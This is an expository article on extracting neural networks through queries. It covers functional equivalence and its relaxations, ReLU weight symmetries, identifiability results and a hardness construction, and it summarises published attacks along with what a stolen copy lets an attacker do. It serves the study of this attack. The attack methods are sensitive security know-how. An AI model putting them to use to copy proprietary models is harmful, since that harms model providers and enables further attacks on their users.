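# Functional equivalence in neural network extraction: the exact definition and its (ε, δ) relaxation

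## Model extraction and the terms used to describe it

Model extraction is an attack in which someone copies a machine learning model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. Many companies keep their trained models on their own servers and sell access by the query, so customers can use a model without seeing its parameters. Researchers judge the copy by several standards. The strictest one that queries alone can reach is functional equivalence, which means that the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

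The network under attack is the victim model, written f. The attacker cannot inspect it and can only query it through an oracle, an interface that accepts an input x and returns some form of f(x). The attacker chooses the inputs, usually basing each new query on earlier answers, and then produces an extracted model, written f̂. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) studies an idealised version of this setting, in which the oracle leaks nothing through timing or other side channels. The paper's oracle represents a paid prediction service, a model that a company ships on a device in obfuscated form, or a cryptographic protocol that lets one party run another's model without seeing it.

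Carlini and his co-authors argue that extraction is a code-breaking problem. The weights correspond to the secret key, each query to a plaintext chosen by the attacker, and each answer to the ciphertext. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, count 64 bits per parameter, so a network with 25,120 parameters has a key of about 1.6 million bits, which is far too long to guess. But neural networks are not designed to withstand chosen queries, as ciphers have been for decades.

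### ReLU networks and their notation

Most of this research concerns fully connected ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Layer j multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A⁽ʲ⁾ and adds a bias vector b⁽ʲ⁾, giving A⁽ʲ⁾x + b⁽ʲ⁾. Between layers, the network applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry of the resulting vector. Each unit that applies ReLU is called a hidden neuron. The designer chooses the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the width of each, and training sets the weights and biases.

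The smallest example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1

The hidden neuron has weight 2 and bias −4, and the output layer has weight 3 and bias 1. At x = 1 the neuron receives 2 − 4 = −2, ReLU turns this into 0, and f(1) = 1. At x = 5 it receives 10 − 4 = 6, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and f(5) = 3·6 + 1 = 19. The graph is flat at height 1 until x = 2, where the neuron switches on and the graph bends into a line of slope 6. A larger network has many such bends with straight pieces between them, so its function is piecewise linear. Inputs at which some neuron is exactly at its switching point are called critical points, and the cryptanalytic attacks work by finding them.

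Papers describe an architecture by listing its widths. A 784-32-1 network takes 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits), has one hidden layer of 32 neurons, and returns one number. The toy network above is 1-1-1. A 784-32-1 network has 784·32 + 32 = 25,120 weights. Carlini and his co-authors give this figure as its parameter count, which leaves out the 33 biases. They call a network with one hidden layer "1-deep", but Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call it "two-layer" in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, because they count the output layer too.

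### What the oracle returns

A classifier computes one raw output, or logit, per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by replacing each logit zᵢ with exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. The provider can disclose the result at any of these stages. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five kinds of answer. The table shows each kind for a made-up classifier whose logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and −1.

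| Kind of answer | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Label | cat |
| Label and score | cat, 0.705 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.705, dog 0.259 |
| All scores | cat 0.705, dog 0.259, horse 0.035 |
| Raw output (logits) | cat 2, dog 1, horse −1 |

The attacker learns more with each step down the table. In the hard-label setting, the oracle returns only the label. Chen and colleagues point out that when the network has a single output, the attacker learns from the label only whether f(x) is above zero. The toy network's output never falls below 1, so a hard-label attacker would get the same answer to every query and learn nothing about where the bend lies.

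Machine learning services have varied in what they return to users. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence scores along with the label. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, assume that users normally see only the label.

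### The standard assumptions

The 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov lists six conditions, and most later work in the field starts from some version of them:

- The attacker knows the architecture.
- The attacker can submit any vector of real numbers, including ones that look nothing like a real image.
- The oracle returns the raw output.
- The victim computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which carries about sixteen significant digits.
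- The output is a single number.
- Every activation function is a ReLU.

Carlini and colleagues consider only the ReLU condition fundamental, because their attack needs a piecewise linear function. The conditions still narrow the result considerably. In the slides for their talk, they ask whether queries can reveal a network's hidden parameters and answer "Yes" with an asterisk. The footnote restricts this answer to small fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, 64-bit precision throughout, and no pathological worst-case construction.

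Researchers have since relaxed several of these conditions, though seldom all at once. In 2024, Chen, Dong and their co-authors removed the need for raw outputs but kept the other conditions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, note that almost every earlier attack assumes the architecture is known. Their attack tries widths of 1, 2, 3 and so on for each hidden layer until the recovery process shows the pattern that only the right width produces, but it still needs raw outputs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, extended label-only attacks to a type of convolutional network that applies one small filter across a whole image.

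The requirement for high precision has been harder to remove. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), polynomial-time query attacks still typically depend on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and they do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional models studied in that paper. A public image classifier that accepts only 8-bit pixels and returns only a label also does not meet the attacks' combined conditions on inputs and outputs. An attack's published score may therefore not carry over from the experiment to a commercial service.

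### Four goals

Jagielski and his co-authors sorted the aims of extraction into four kinds, from most to least precise. Here θ stands for the victim's weights and biases, and θ̂ for the copy's.

Exact extraction asks for the same architecture and the same parameters:

θ̂ = θ

The authors call this definition a strawman, since many different sets of weights compute the same function and no query can tell them apart.

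Functional equivalence drops the demand on the weights and keeps the demand on behaviour. With X as the set of all possible inputs, it requires

f̂(x) = f(x) for every x in X

This is the hardest goal that input-output pairs alone allow.

Fidelity replaces "every input" with a distribution. The attacker fixes a distribution D_F over inputs and a function sim that scores how similar two outputs are, and then tries to maximise

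Pr over x ∼ D_F of [ sim(f̂(x), f(x)) ]

In their experiments, sim measures label agreement, so it is 1 if the two models name the same class and 0 if they do not. A fidelity of 95% means that the copy and the victim chose the same label on 95% of inputs from D_F. Interpreting this figure requires knowing what D_F was, since it might be ordinary test images, test images with small perturbations, or random noise.

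Task accuracy compares the copy with the truth. For inputs x with true labels y, drawn from the distribution D_A of the real task, the attacker tries to maximise

Pr over (x, y) ∼ D_A of [ arg maxᵢ f̂(x)ᵢ = y ]

where arg max picks out the class with the largest output. The victim does not appear in this formula at all.

The victim's mistakes show the difference between fidelity and task accuracy. Suppose the victim classifies nine of ten digits correctly but labels the tenth, a 7, as a 1. A copy that makes the same ten predictions has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that labels the 7 correctly and otherwise agrees with the victim has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. With real models the two figures are often close. Using 4,000 queries, Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy of a classifier for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The victim had 95.75% accuracy,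 and the copy reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. Both of the copy's figures were measured on photographs like those in the training set, so they don't describe its behaviour on other kinds of input.

Some writers define the field more broadly. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), for example, also includes working out the architecture and reconstructing the training data among the aims of extraction.

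### Who wants which copy

Jagielski and his co-authors separate attackers by motive. A thief wants the product without paying for it, since training is expensive and the search for a good design often costs more than the final training run. This attacker needs only task accuracy and has no reason to reproduce the victim's mistakes. The attack itself can cost very little. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models, which have one weight per input and a single bias, with one query per unknown parameter. This took 41 queries on average and would have cost less than ten cents at Google's 2016 prices.

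Other attackers want a copy for reconnaissance before a further attack on the victim. To fool a classifier, an attacker can search the copy at leisure for adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause an error), and more of them will work against the victim if the copy is faithful. To find out whether a particular record was in the training data, an attacker needs a copy that closely reproduces the victim's confidence. These attackers care about fidelity on inputs that may be far from typical. A functionally equivalent copy serves them best, because it also lets them examine internal representations for traits of the input that the network was never meant to pick up. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that attackers can fine-tune the stolen model for harmful purposes, out of reach of the provider's access controls.

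A reconnaissance copy does not have to be perfect. Tramèr and his co-authors attacked a face recognition model covering 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the model directly would have taken around 800,000 queries. Instead, they extracted a copy with 41,216 queries and used it to reconstruct the faces offline. The copy's class probabilities were off by roughly one part in a thousand, and the faces were visually indistinguishable from those obtained with the true model.

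### Where the definitions came from

Researchers usually trace the problem to the early 1990s, and Shen and colleagues cite work by Baum from 1991. The security version begins with Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, who considered a spammer facing a linear spam filter, which adds up a weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer can send test messages and see only whether they get through. Lowd and Meek say the spammer's goal is to find a small change that gets a message past the filter, rather than a perfect model of it. In working toward that goal, they proved that for linear classifiers with continuous features, an attacker can find every weight, up to a common scale, to within a factor of 1 + ε using a polynomial number of queries. (Their ε limits the error in the weights, and their δ is a lower bound on the ratio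 between two weights, so neither symbol has its later meaning.) Jagielski and his co-authors classify this result as functional equivalence, which is reasonable for a linear model because the weights and the threshold determine every decision.

Tramèr and his co-authors took the attack to commercial services and, more importantly for the later definitions, measured the copy in two ways. Their test error is the share of held-out data on which the copy and the victim give different labels. Their uniform error uses a set U of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space:

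R_unif(f, f̂) = (1/|U|) · Σ over x in U of d(f(x), f̂(x))

Here d is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they differ. The estimates were stable with 10,000 inputs in U, and R_unif approximates the fraction of the input space on which the two models disagree.

The two measures can diverge. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, a copy made with 1,112 queries agreed with the victim on 98.17% of the test data but on only 94.32% of the uniform inputs. With 11,125 queries, the figures were 99.96% and 99.99%. Uniform error is a forerunner of the modern score, since it covers the whole domain and gives the fraction of inputs on which the copy fails. But it counts only label changes and sets no tolerance for differences in the raw outputs, so two networks with quite different raw outputs can have a uniform error of zero. The paper also compares class probabilities, but as an average distance,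 which can hide a few large errors among many small ones.

Jagielski and his co-authors then gave the four goals their present names and built what they describe as the first practical attack to achieve functional equivalence through ordinary queries, for networks with one hidden layer. A year later, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended extraction to deeper networks. Their copies were extremely close to the original networks but not identical, so they introduced (ε, δ)-functional equivalence to evaluate them. This definition allows an error of up to ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs.

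## Why identical weights cannot be the goal

Exact extraction fails as a goal because queries cannot distinguish between weights that compute the same function. An attacker can at best learn which set of equivalent networks the victim belongs to. Mathematicians call such a set an equivalence class. Two weight settings θ and θ′ belong to the same class when

f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every input x

A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that keeps the network in its functional equivalence class. Some symmetries exist in every ReLU network and are easy to allow for, but others exist only in particular networks and are much harder to rule out.

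### Permutation, rescaling and sign flips

Permutation reorders the neurons within a hidden layer. The next layer takes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. In matrix terms, permutation reorders the rows of A⁽¹⁾ and the entries of b⁽¹⁾, and the columns of A⁽²⁾ to match. The 32 hidden neurons of a 784-32-1 network have 32! possible orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and all of them give the same function.

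Rescaling relies on a property of ReLU. For any positive number c,

ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z)

This means that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the function unchanged. Taking c = 2 in the toy network from the previous section gives

3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1 = 1.5·ReLU(4x − 8) + 1

At x = 5, the original returns 19, and the rescaled version also returns 1.5·12 + 1 = 19. Since c can be any positive number, even this one-neuron network has infinitely many equivalent weight settings.

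A negative factor changes the function. With c = −1 the toy network becomes −3·ReLU(−2x + 4) + 1. At x = 5 the neuron's input is −6, ReLU turns this into 0, and the network returns 1 instead of 19. The bend is still at x = 2, but the neuron is active to the left of it instead of the right.

Signs are therefore a separate problem for attackers. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) first recovers each neuron's incoming weights up to an unknown factor, then searches separately for that factor's sign. The next layer can compensate if only the factor's size is wrong, but if the sign is wrong, the copy generally computes a different function.

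Networks with other activation functions have different symmetries. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged: 3·tanh(0.5) and −3·tanh(−0.5) are both about 1.386. Doubling the incoming weights and bias while halving the outgoing weights does change the output: 1.5·tanh(1) is about 1.142. Permutations and sign flips give a tanh network with 32 hidden neurons a huge but finite number of equivalent settings, 32!·2³².

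### Dead neurons

A dead neuron never contributes to the output. Jagielski and colleagues point out that adding dead neurons to a network does not change its behaviour, so two equivalent networks can have different widths. If the victim contains a dead neuron, some of its weights have no effect that a query could detect.

Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer computes ReLU(−2h₁ − h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two neurons in the first layer. Those outputs are never negative, so the input to its ReLU is always −1 or less and the neuron always returns 0. Changing its first weight from −2 to −7 doesn't change the network's output. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call such a neuron "stably unactivated", because it stays off when its weights change slightly.

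If inputs can be any real numbers, a neuron in the first hidden layer with non-zero incoming weights is active for some input, but it may be dead on a smaller domain. For example, ReLU(−x₁ − 1) is active only when x₁ is below −1, which never happens if x₁ is a pixel value between 0 and 1. The size of an equivalence class therefore depends on the domain, since two networks can give the same outputs on every possible image but differ on vectors that are not images.

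A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero causes a similar ambiguity. It outputs a constant, which the next layer's bias could supply instead. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) excludes these cases by requiring every hidden neuron to lie on a full path of non-zero weights through the network.

### Hidden symmetries

Researchers call permutation and positive rescaling the trivial symmetries of a ReLU network. Any other weight symmetry is a hidden symmetry. Dead neurons produce hidden symmetries, but so can neurons that all do useful work. Consider this function of two inputs:

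ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

Flipping the sign inside all three neurons gives

ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 2) the first version gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the second gives 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. They agree everywhere because of the identity

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

By this identity, flipping one neuron lowers the sum by that neuron's input z. Flipping all three lowers it by x₁ + x₂ + (−x₁ − x₂), which is zero. No permutation or positive rescaling turns one version into the other, because each flipped neuron is active on the opposite side of its bend.

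The same reasoning shows when this can happen in any network with one hidden layer and one output. Let neuron i have incoming weights aᵢ, bias bᵢ and outgoing weight vᵢ. Flipping a group of neurons lowers the output by the sum of vᵢ(aᵢ·x + bᵢ) over the group. The output bias can absorb the constant part, so the flip is a symmetry if the vectors vᵢaᵢ in the group add up to zero. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that, apart from a short list of immediate symmetries, the only symmetries a network with one hidden layer can have are flips based on this identity. It also proves that weight settings with only the trivial symmetries are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any weight setting. For instance, a tiny change to the weights in the three-neuron example can break its symmetry.

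*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, credits a 2020 paper by Petzka and co-authors with proving that networks with one hidden layer have only the trivial symmetries unless two neurons switch on along the same line or plane. The three neurons above are a counterexample to this claim as worded, because they switch along three different lines, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0. The survey may have misstated the result, since Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, cite the same paper for finding symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling.

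Deeper networks have more ways to hide a weight. Grigsby and colleagues describe pairs of neurons in consecutive layers that are never active together. Take h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) in the first layer, and this neuron in the second:

g = ReLU(w·h₁ + h₂ − 1)

If w is zero or negative, g is off whenever h₁ is on, and when h₁ is off, w is multiplied by zero. So w = −1 and w = −7 give the same function, although neither h₁ nor g is dead. Grigsby and colleagues list two further mechanisms. A later layer can flatten bends that earlier layers created, which erases the effect of the weights that produced them. The outputs of a layer can also all lie in a flat subspace, so the next layer's weights can vary in directions that no input reaches.

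Some symmetries involve several layers at once. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers has a unique setting up to the trivial symmetries, but the network as a whole does not. Even the number of layers can be ambiguous. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give this example:

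ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one, but both return 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is greater than 1. Zhang and Bölcskei translate each network into a formula of a logic in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Setting aside degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the rules of that logic can turn one formula into the other. These rules account for all symmetries of ReLU networks, including those that span three or more layers.

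### When only the trivial symmetries remain

A weight setting is identifiable if its equivalence class contains only its permutations and rescalings (or, for tanh, permutations and sign flips). Any functionally equivalent copy of an identifiable victim with the same architecture therefore has the victim's weights up to these transformations, which is as close to exact extraction as queries allow.

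The oldest identifiability theorems concern sigmoidal networks, whose activation functions are S-shaped like tanh. Grillo and Montúfar credit Fefferman (1994) with showing that, under certain conditions, a tanh network's function determines its architecture and weights up to the standard symmetries. Zhang and Bölcskei cite a 2021 result by Vlačić and Bölcskei that, apart from reordering neurons, all the ambiguity in tanh networks comes from the identity tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

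For ReLU networks, the theorems rely on the geometry of the bends. The critical points of each neuron form its switching surface. In the first layer this surface is flat. In later layers it bends where it crosses the surface of an earlier neuron, so the crossings show which neuron comes first. Rolnick and Körding (2020) used this to reconstruct weights. As Grigsby and colleagues restate their theorem, a network has no hidden symmetries if it meets three conditions:

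- The surfaces cross in general position, so that no more of them meet at a point than their number of dimensions would lead one to expect.
- For every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the two surfaces cross somewhere.
- Each region on which the function is linear corresponds to a single pattern of active and inactive neurons, so no bend disappears from the output.

Ramakrishnan found a counterexample to the version of this theorem that Grigsby and colleagues set out in their appendix. The network

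ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

satisfies the conditions. Flipping the signs inside all three neurons and changing the final −6 to −10 gives the same function, and both versions return −4 at (3, 1). According to Ramakrishnan, the conditions can at best show that no nearby setting computes the same function, and he leaves even that as a conjecture.

Other theorems show that a given architecture has at least some identifiable weight settings. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved this for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose hidden layers each have at least two neurons. Their result compares a setting only with other generic settings, meaning those that avoid certain exceptional coincidences among the weights. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) adds sufficient conditions for deep networks, and Grillo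 and Montúfar note that these cover some cases that Phuong and Lampert's do not.

Grigsby and colleagues studied the opposite shape, in which every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. They concluded that the identifiable settings have positive volume, so randomly drawn weights have some chance of being identifiable. Their proof uses the appendix result that Ramakrishnan disputes. Grillo and Montúfar have since used their own sufficient condition to prove a broader theorem, which covers every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. They compare each setting with all others, including the exceptional ones.

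The networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020 all have architectures of this kind. The theorem guarantees an open set of identifiable parameter settings for each architecture, but a trained network may lie outside that set, so the theorem does not show that these particular networks were identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks that no smaller version of the same architecture can reproduce, but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function, so removing unnecessary neurons would not guarantee identifiability.

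### How many parameters are free

Each hidden neuron has one arbitrary scale factor, so in a network with m parameters and n hidden neurons, rescaling leaves m − n recoverable numbers. The toy network has four parameters (2, −4, 3 and 1) and one hidden neuron, which leaves three. They are the position of the bend in its graph (x = 2), the slope to the right of the bend (6) and the height of the flat part (1).

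Chen and colleagues apply this count to the networks from 2020, again leaving the biases out of m.

| Network | m | n | m − n | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 32 | 25,088 | 0.13% |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 128 | 100,352 | 0.13% |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 20 | 190 | 9.5% |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 60 | 3,960 | 1.5% |

(Both papers also list a 10-20-20-1 network with 420 parameters, but 10·20 + 20·20 + 20 is 620.)

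Permutation does not reduce the number of free parameters, because there are only finitely many orders. For the 784-32-1 network, not having to find the right order saves the attacker about 118 bits out of roughly 1.6 million. The trivial symmetries therefore rule out exact extraction without making functionally equivalent extraction much easier. In the hard-label setting, the attacker also cannot recover the overall scale of the output.

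Grillo and Montúfar's theorem implies that the functional dimension is m − n, with biases included in m, for every architecture it covers. Functional dimension is the largest number of independent ways in which tiny weight changes can alter the function. The number can be lower at a particular weight setting, because a continuous hidden symmetry lets the weights change in further directions without altering the function.

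Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures, with the input as wide as the hidden layers. For each network, they calculated the rank of a matrix that records how the output at many random inputs responds to each weight. With three hidden layers, 25% of the networks had the maximum rank at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares at the same widths were 1%, 3% and 5%.

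Most of these deeper networks seem to have some freedom in their weights beyond rescaling. The method can miss directions that matter only for inputs outside the sample, so the true shares may be higher. It also cannot detect isolated alternatives such as the three-neuron flip. The networks had random starting weights, and Grigsby and colleagues leave open how training affects these results.

### Whether similar functions have similar weights

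A real copy's outputs match the victim's only approximately. Does this imply that their weights are also approximately equal, after reordering and rescaling the copy's neurons to line up with the victim's?

An attacker who recovers accurate weights does get accurate outputs. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) notes that the map from weights to functions is locally Lipschitz, so on a bounded set of inputs, a small change in the weights changes the outputs at most proportionally.

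Networks that compute similar functions need not have similar weights, because of symmetries. For example, the toy network and its rescaled version have identical outputs but different weights. The 2019 paper therefore also covers a weaker property, inverse stability. The map from weights to functions is inverse stable if, whenever a second network computes nearly the same function as a network with weights θ, some weight setting for the second function lies close to θ, with a fixed rule for how close. This definition allows for hidden symmetries as well as the trivial ones.

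Inverse stability fails in general. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that there are networks whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere while every choice of weights for them grows without limit. A narrow bump shows how this can happen:

100·ReLU(x) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.0001) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.0002)

This function rises from 0 to 0.01 at x = 0.0001, returns to 0 at x = 0.0002 and is zero everywhere else. It stays within 0.01 of zero but has a slope of 100. The slope is a sum of products of incoming and outgoing weights, so with three neurons at least one product must be 33 or more in absolute value, and one of its two weights must be at least 5.7 in absolute value. A bump a tenth as high can have a slope of 1,000, which requires even larger weights. If the victim returned zero everywhere and all its weights were zero, these copies would get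 closer to it in output but further from it in weights, and reordering or rescaling the neurons would not prevent this.

A neuron that barely affects the output causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose its incoming weights have length 1 and its outgoing weight is 10⁻⁹. Completely changing the direction of the incoming weights then changes the output by only about a billionth on inputs of ordinary size. A copy can therefore have entirely wrong incoming weights for this neuron and still match the victim's outputs almost perfectly.

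Published extractions offer little evidence on how often such cases arise in practice. For the 80-40-20-1 network, Carlini and colleagues report that the copy's outputs differ from the original's by at most 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴ and its aligned weights by at most 2⁻³⁹·⁷, both roughly one trillionth. But their attack computes the weights directly from the critical points, so the outputs are accurate because the weights are. The result therefore doesn't show whether a copy with accurate outputs must have accurate weights.

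The experiments by Biswas and colleagues come closer to such a test, since their later stages fit the copy to the victim's labels. In 40 runs on their two smallest synthetic victims, the copies matched the victim's label on 98.9% to 99.92% of 5,000 fresh inputs. When Biswas and colleagues prevented their sign search from using the victim's weights, it recovered the signs less accurately, but the finished copies still closely matched the victim's predictions. Labels are a coarse measure, though, and comparing raw outputs might have revealed the wrong signs.

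## Exact functional equivalence as the strongest goal

Functional equivalence requires f̂(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain X. It follows that the copy has perfect fidelity, however one measures it, and the same task accuracy as the victim.

For fidelity, take any distribution D_F over X and any function sim that gives a score of 1 to two identical outputs. The copy and the victim return the same output at every input, so

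sim(f̂(x), f(x)) = sim(f(x), f(x)) = 1

and the probability that defines fidelity is also 1. The choice of D_F plays no part in this argument. Jagielski and colleagues accordingly describe functional equivalence as perfect fidelity on all distributions and all similarity functions.

A functionally equivalent copy has the same task accuracy as the victim. Identical outputs have the same largest entry, so both models predict the same class on every input and are correct on the same inputs. If the victim has 95.75% accuracy, so does the copy. A copy that corrected some of the victim's mistakes would be more accurate but no longer functionally equivalent.

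Exact extraction is stricter still, since identical weights always give identical functions, but weight symmetries put it out of reach of queries.

### Why matching on test points is not enough

The converse fails, because a copy can match the victim on every test point and differ from it in between. Take the toy network from the first section, f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1, and this copy:

f̂(x) = f(x) + 40·[ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 3.5) + ReLU(x − 4)]

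The expression in square brackets has a tent-shaped graph. It is zero up to x = 3, rises to 0.5 at x = 3.5, falls back to zero at x = 4 and stays there. On the test points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both networks return 1, 1, 1, 7, 13 and 19, so the copy's fidelity on this test set is 1 under any similarity function. But at x = 3.5, the victim returns 10 and the copy returns 30. Adding more test points doesn't rule out such a mismatch, because a narrower tent always fits between two neighbouring points.

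If sim accepts only identical outputs, a fidelity of 1 on every distribution implies exact functional equivalence. This is because, for each input x, one of those distributions puts all its probability on x. For ReLU networks on the cube [0,1]ᵈ, a fidelity of 1 on the uniform distribution is enough. These networks are continuous, so if two of them differ at one point, they also differ in a small region around it, and that region has positive probability. However, a finite sample cannot show that fidelity is exactly 1.

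Label agreement on every input does not guarantee functional equivalence. A copy that doubles all of the victim's logits, for example from 2, 1 and −1 to 4, 2 and −2, still picks the same class every time. It therefore has perfect label fidelity on every distribution, but its logits are wrong wherever the victim's are not zero.

The definition also assumes exact arithmetic. In theory, rescaling a neuron by a factor of 3 leaves the function unchanged, but a computer rounds at each step, so the last digits of the output may change. Jagielski and colleagues claim functional equivalence for their attack only up to floating-point errors in the extracted weights.

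### Attackers who see more than inputs and outputs

Functional equivalence is the limit for attackers who see only inputs and outputs. An attacker with physical access to the hardware may learn more. According to Jagielski and colleagues, Batina and co-authors (2018) recovered the weights of an MNIST network by measuring electromagnetic emissions from the microprocessor running it. Because those emissions depend on the individual calculations as well as the final answer, they can in principle reveal the order and scale of the neurons, which queries cannot.

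Side channels are not necessarily more precise than queries alone. Batina and co-authors used side channels to recover weights with an average error of 0.0025. For a network of similar size, Jagielski and colleagues used only queries and recovered the first weight matrix with an average error of 0.0000009, up to the usual symmetries.

Some attackers can also ask for gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input. Gradients make extraction easier, but they do not let an attacker recover more than a functionally equivalent network, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients wherever that function is differentiable.

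### What the holder of an equivalent copy can do

Someone with an equivalent copy can run any experiment on the victim's function without contacting the provider. They avoid fees and rate limits, and their experiments leave no query log for the provider to search for suspicious patterns. They can also compute gradients and read hidden-layer values, which the oracle did not return.

Any input that fools an equivalent copy also fools the victim. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with extracted MNIST networks of 50,000 to 400,000 parameters. They altered images in 20 small steps, changing no pixel by more than 0.1, until the copy misclassified them. All of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the victim. The largest copy agreed with its victim on only 99.31% of test images, so adversarial examples can transfer perfectly between models that are close but not equivalent.

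Some developers watermark a model by training it to give prearranged answers to a few unusual inputs, so that they can recognise a stolen version. An equivalent copy gives the same answers, so it keeps the watermark, which is a disadvantage for a thief.

Equivalence also does not guarantee that the copy works like the victim internally. Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden neurons, so anything the holder finds in the copy's hidden layers may be absent from the victim's. The two may also respond differently to further training. For example, the toy network is equivalent to the rescaled version 1.5·ReLU(4x − 8) + 1, and both return 19 at x = 5. After one gradient step of size 0.01 to raise the output at that point, the original returns about 21.76 and the rescaled version returns about 21.08.

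### A network that needs pᵏ queries

No attack can achieve functional equivalence efficiently for every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with a network that returns zero everywhere except in one small box of the input space. An attacker who receives raw outputs learns almost nothing until a query lands in the box.

Suppose each input can take p different values between 0 and 1. For 8-bit pixels, p is 256. Choose k of the inputs, and for each one choose an interval from aᵢ to bᵢ that has an allowed value at its midpoint mᵢ and contains no other allowed value. Three neurons in the first hidden layer then produce a tent over this interval:

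τᵢ(x) = 2/(bᵢ − aᵢ) · [ReLU(xᵢ − aᵢ) − 2·ReLU(xᵢ − mᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − bᵢ)]

The tent is zero outside the interval and reaches 1 at the midpoint. A single neuron in the second hidden layer combines the k tents:

f(x) = ReLU(τ₁(x) + … + τₖ(x) − (k − 1))

If any of the chosen inputs lies outside its interval, its tent is 0 and the others add up to at most k − 1, so the last neuron receives at most 0 and the network returns 0. If all k inputs are at their midpoints, the last neuron receives k − (k − 1) = 1. The network is therefore non-zero for exactly one of the pᵏ possible combinations of values.

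The factor 2/(bᵢ − aᵢ) corrects the published proof, which has 1/(bᵢ − aᵢ). The expression in square brackets reaches only (bᵢ − aᵢ)/2, so with the published factor each tent would peak at 1/2. The sum of k tents would then be at most k/2, which never exceeds k − 1 when k is 2 or more, so the network would return zero everywhere. Doubling the factor makes the proof work as intended.

For example, let p = 4 and k = 2, with allowed values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If both intervals run from 0.25 to 0.5, then f(0.375, 0.375) = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and f(0.375, 0.625) = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The other 14 combinations also give 0.

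Suppose the attacker knows that the victim is one of these networks but doesn't know where its box is. There are pᵏ candidates. A non-zero answer identifies the victim, but an answer of zero rules out at most one candidate. In the worst case, every answer is zero and the attacker needs pᵏ − 1 queries to identify the victim. If the victim might also be a network that always returns zero, the attacker needs pᵏ queries. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because all the earlier answers are zero. Queries outside the range from 0 to 1 don't help either, because they also return zero.

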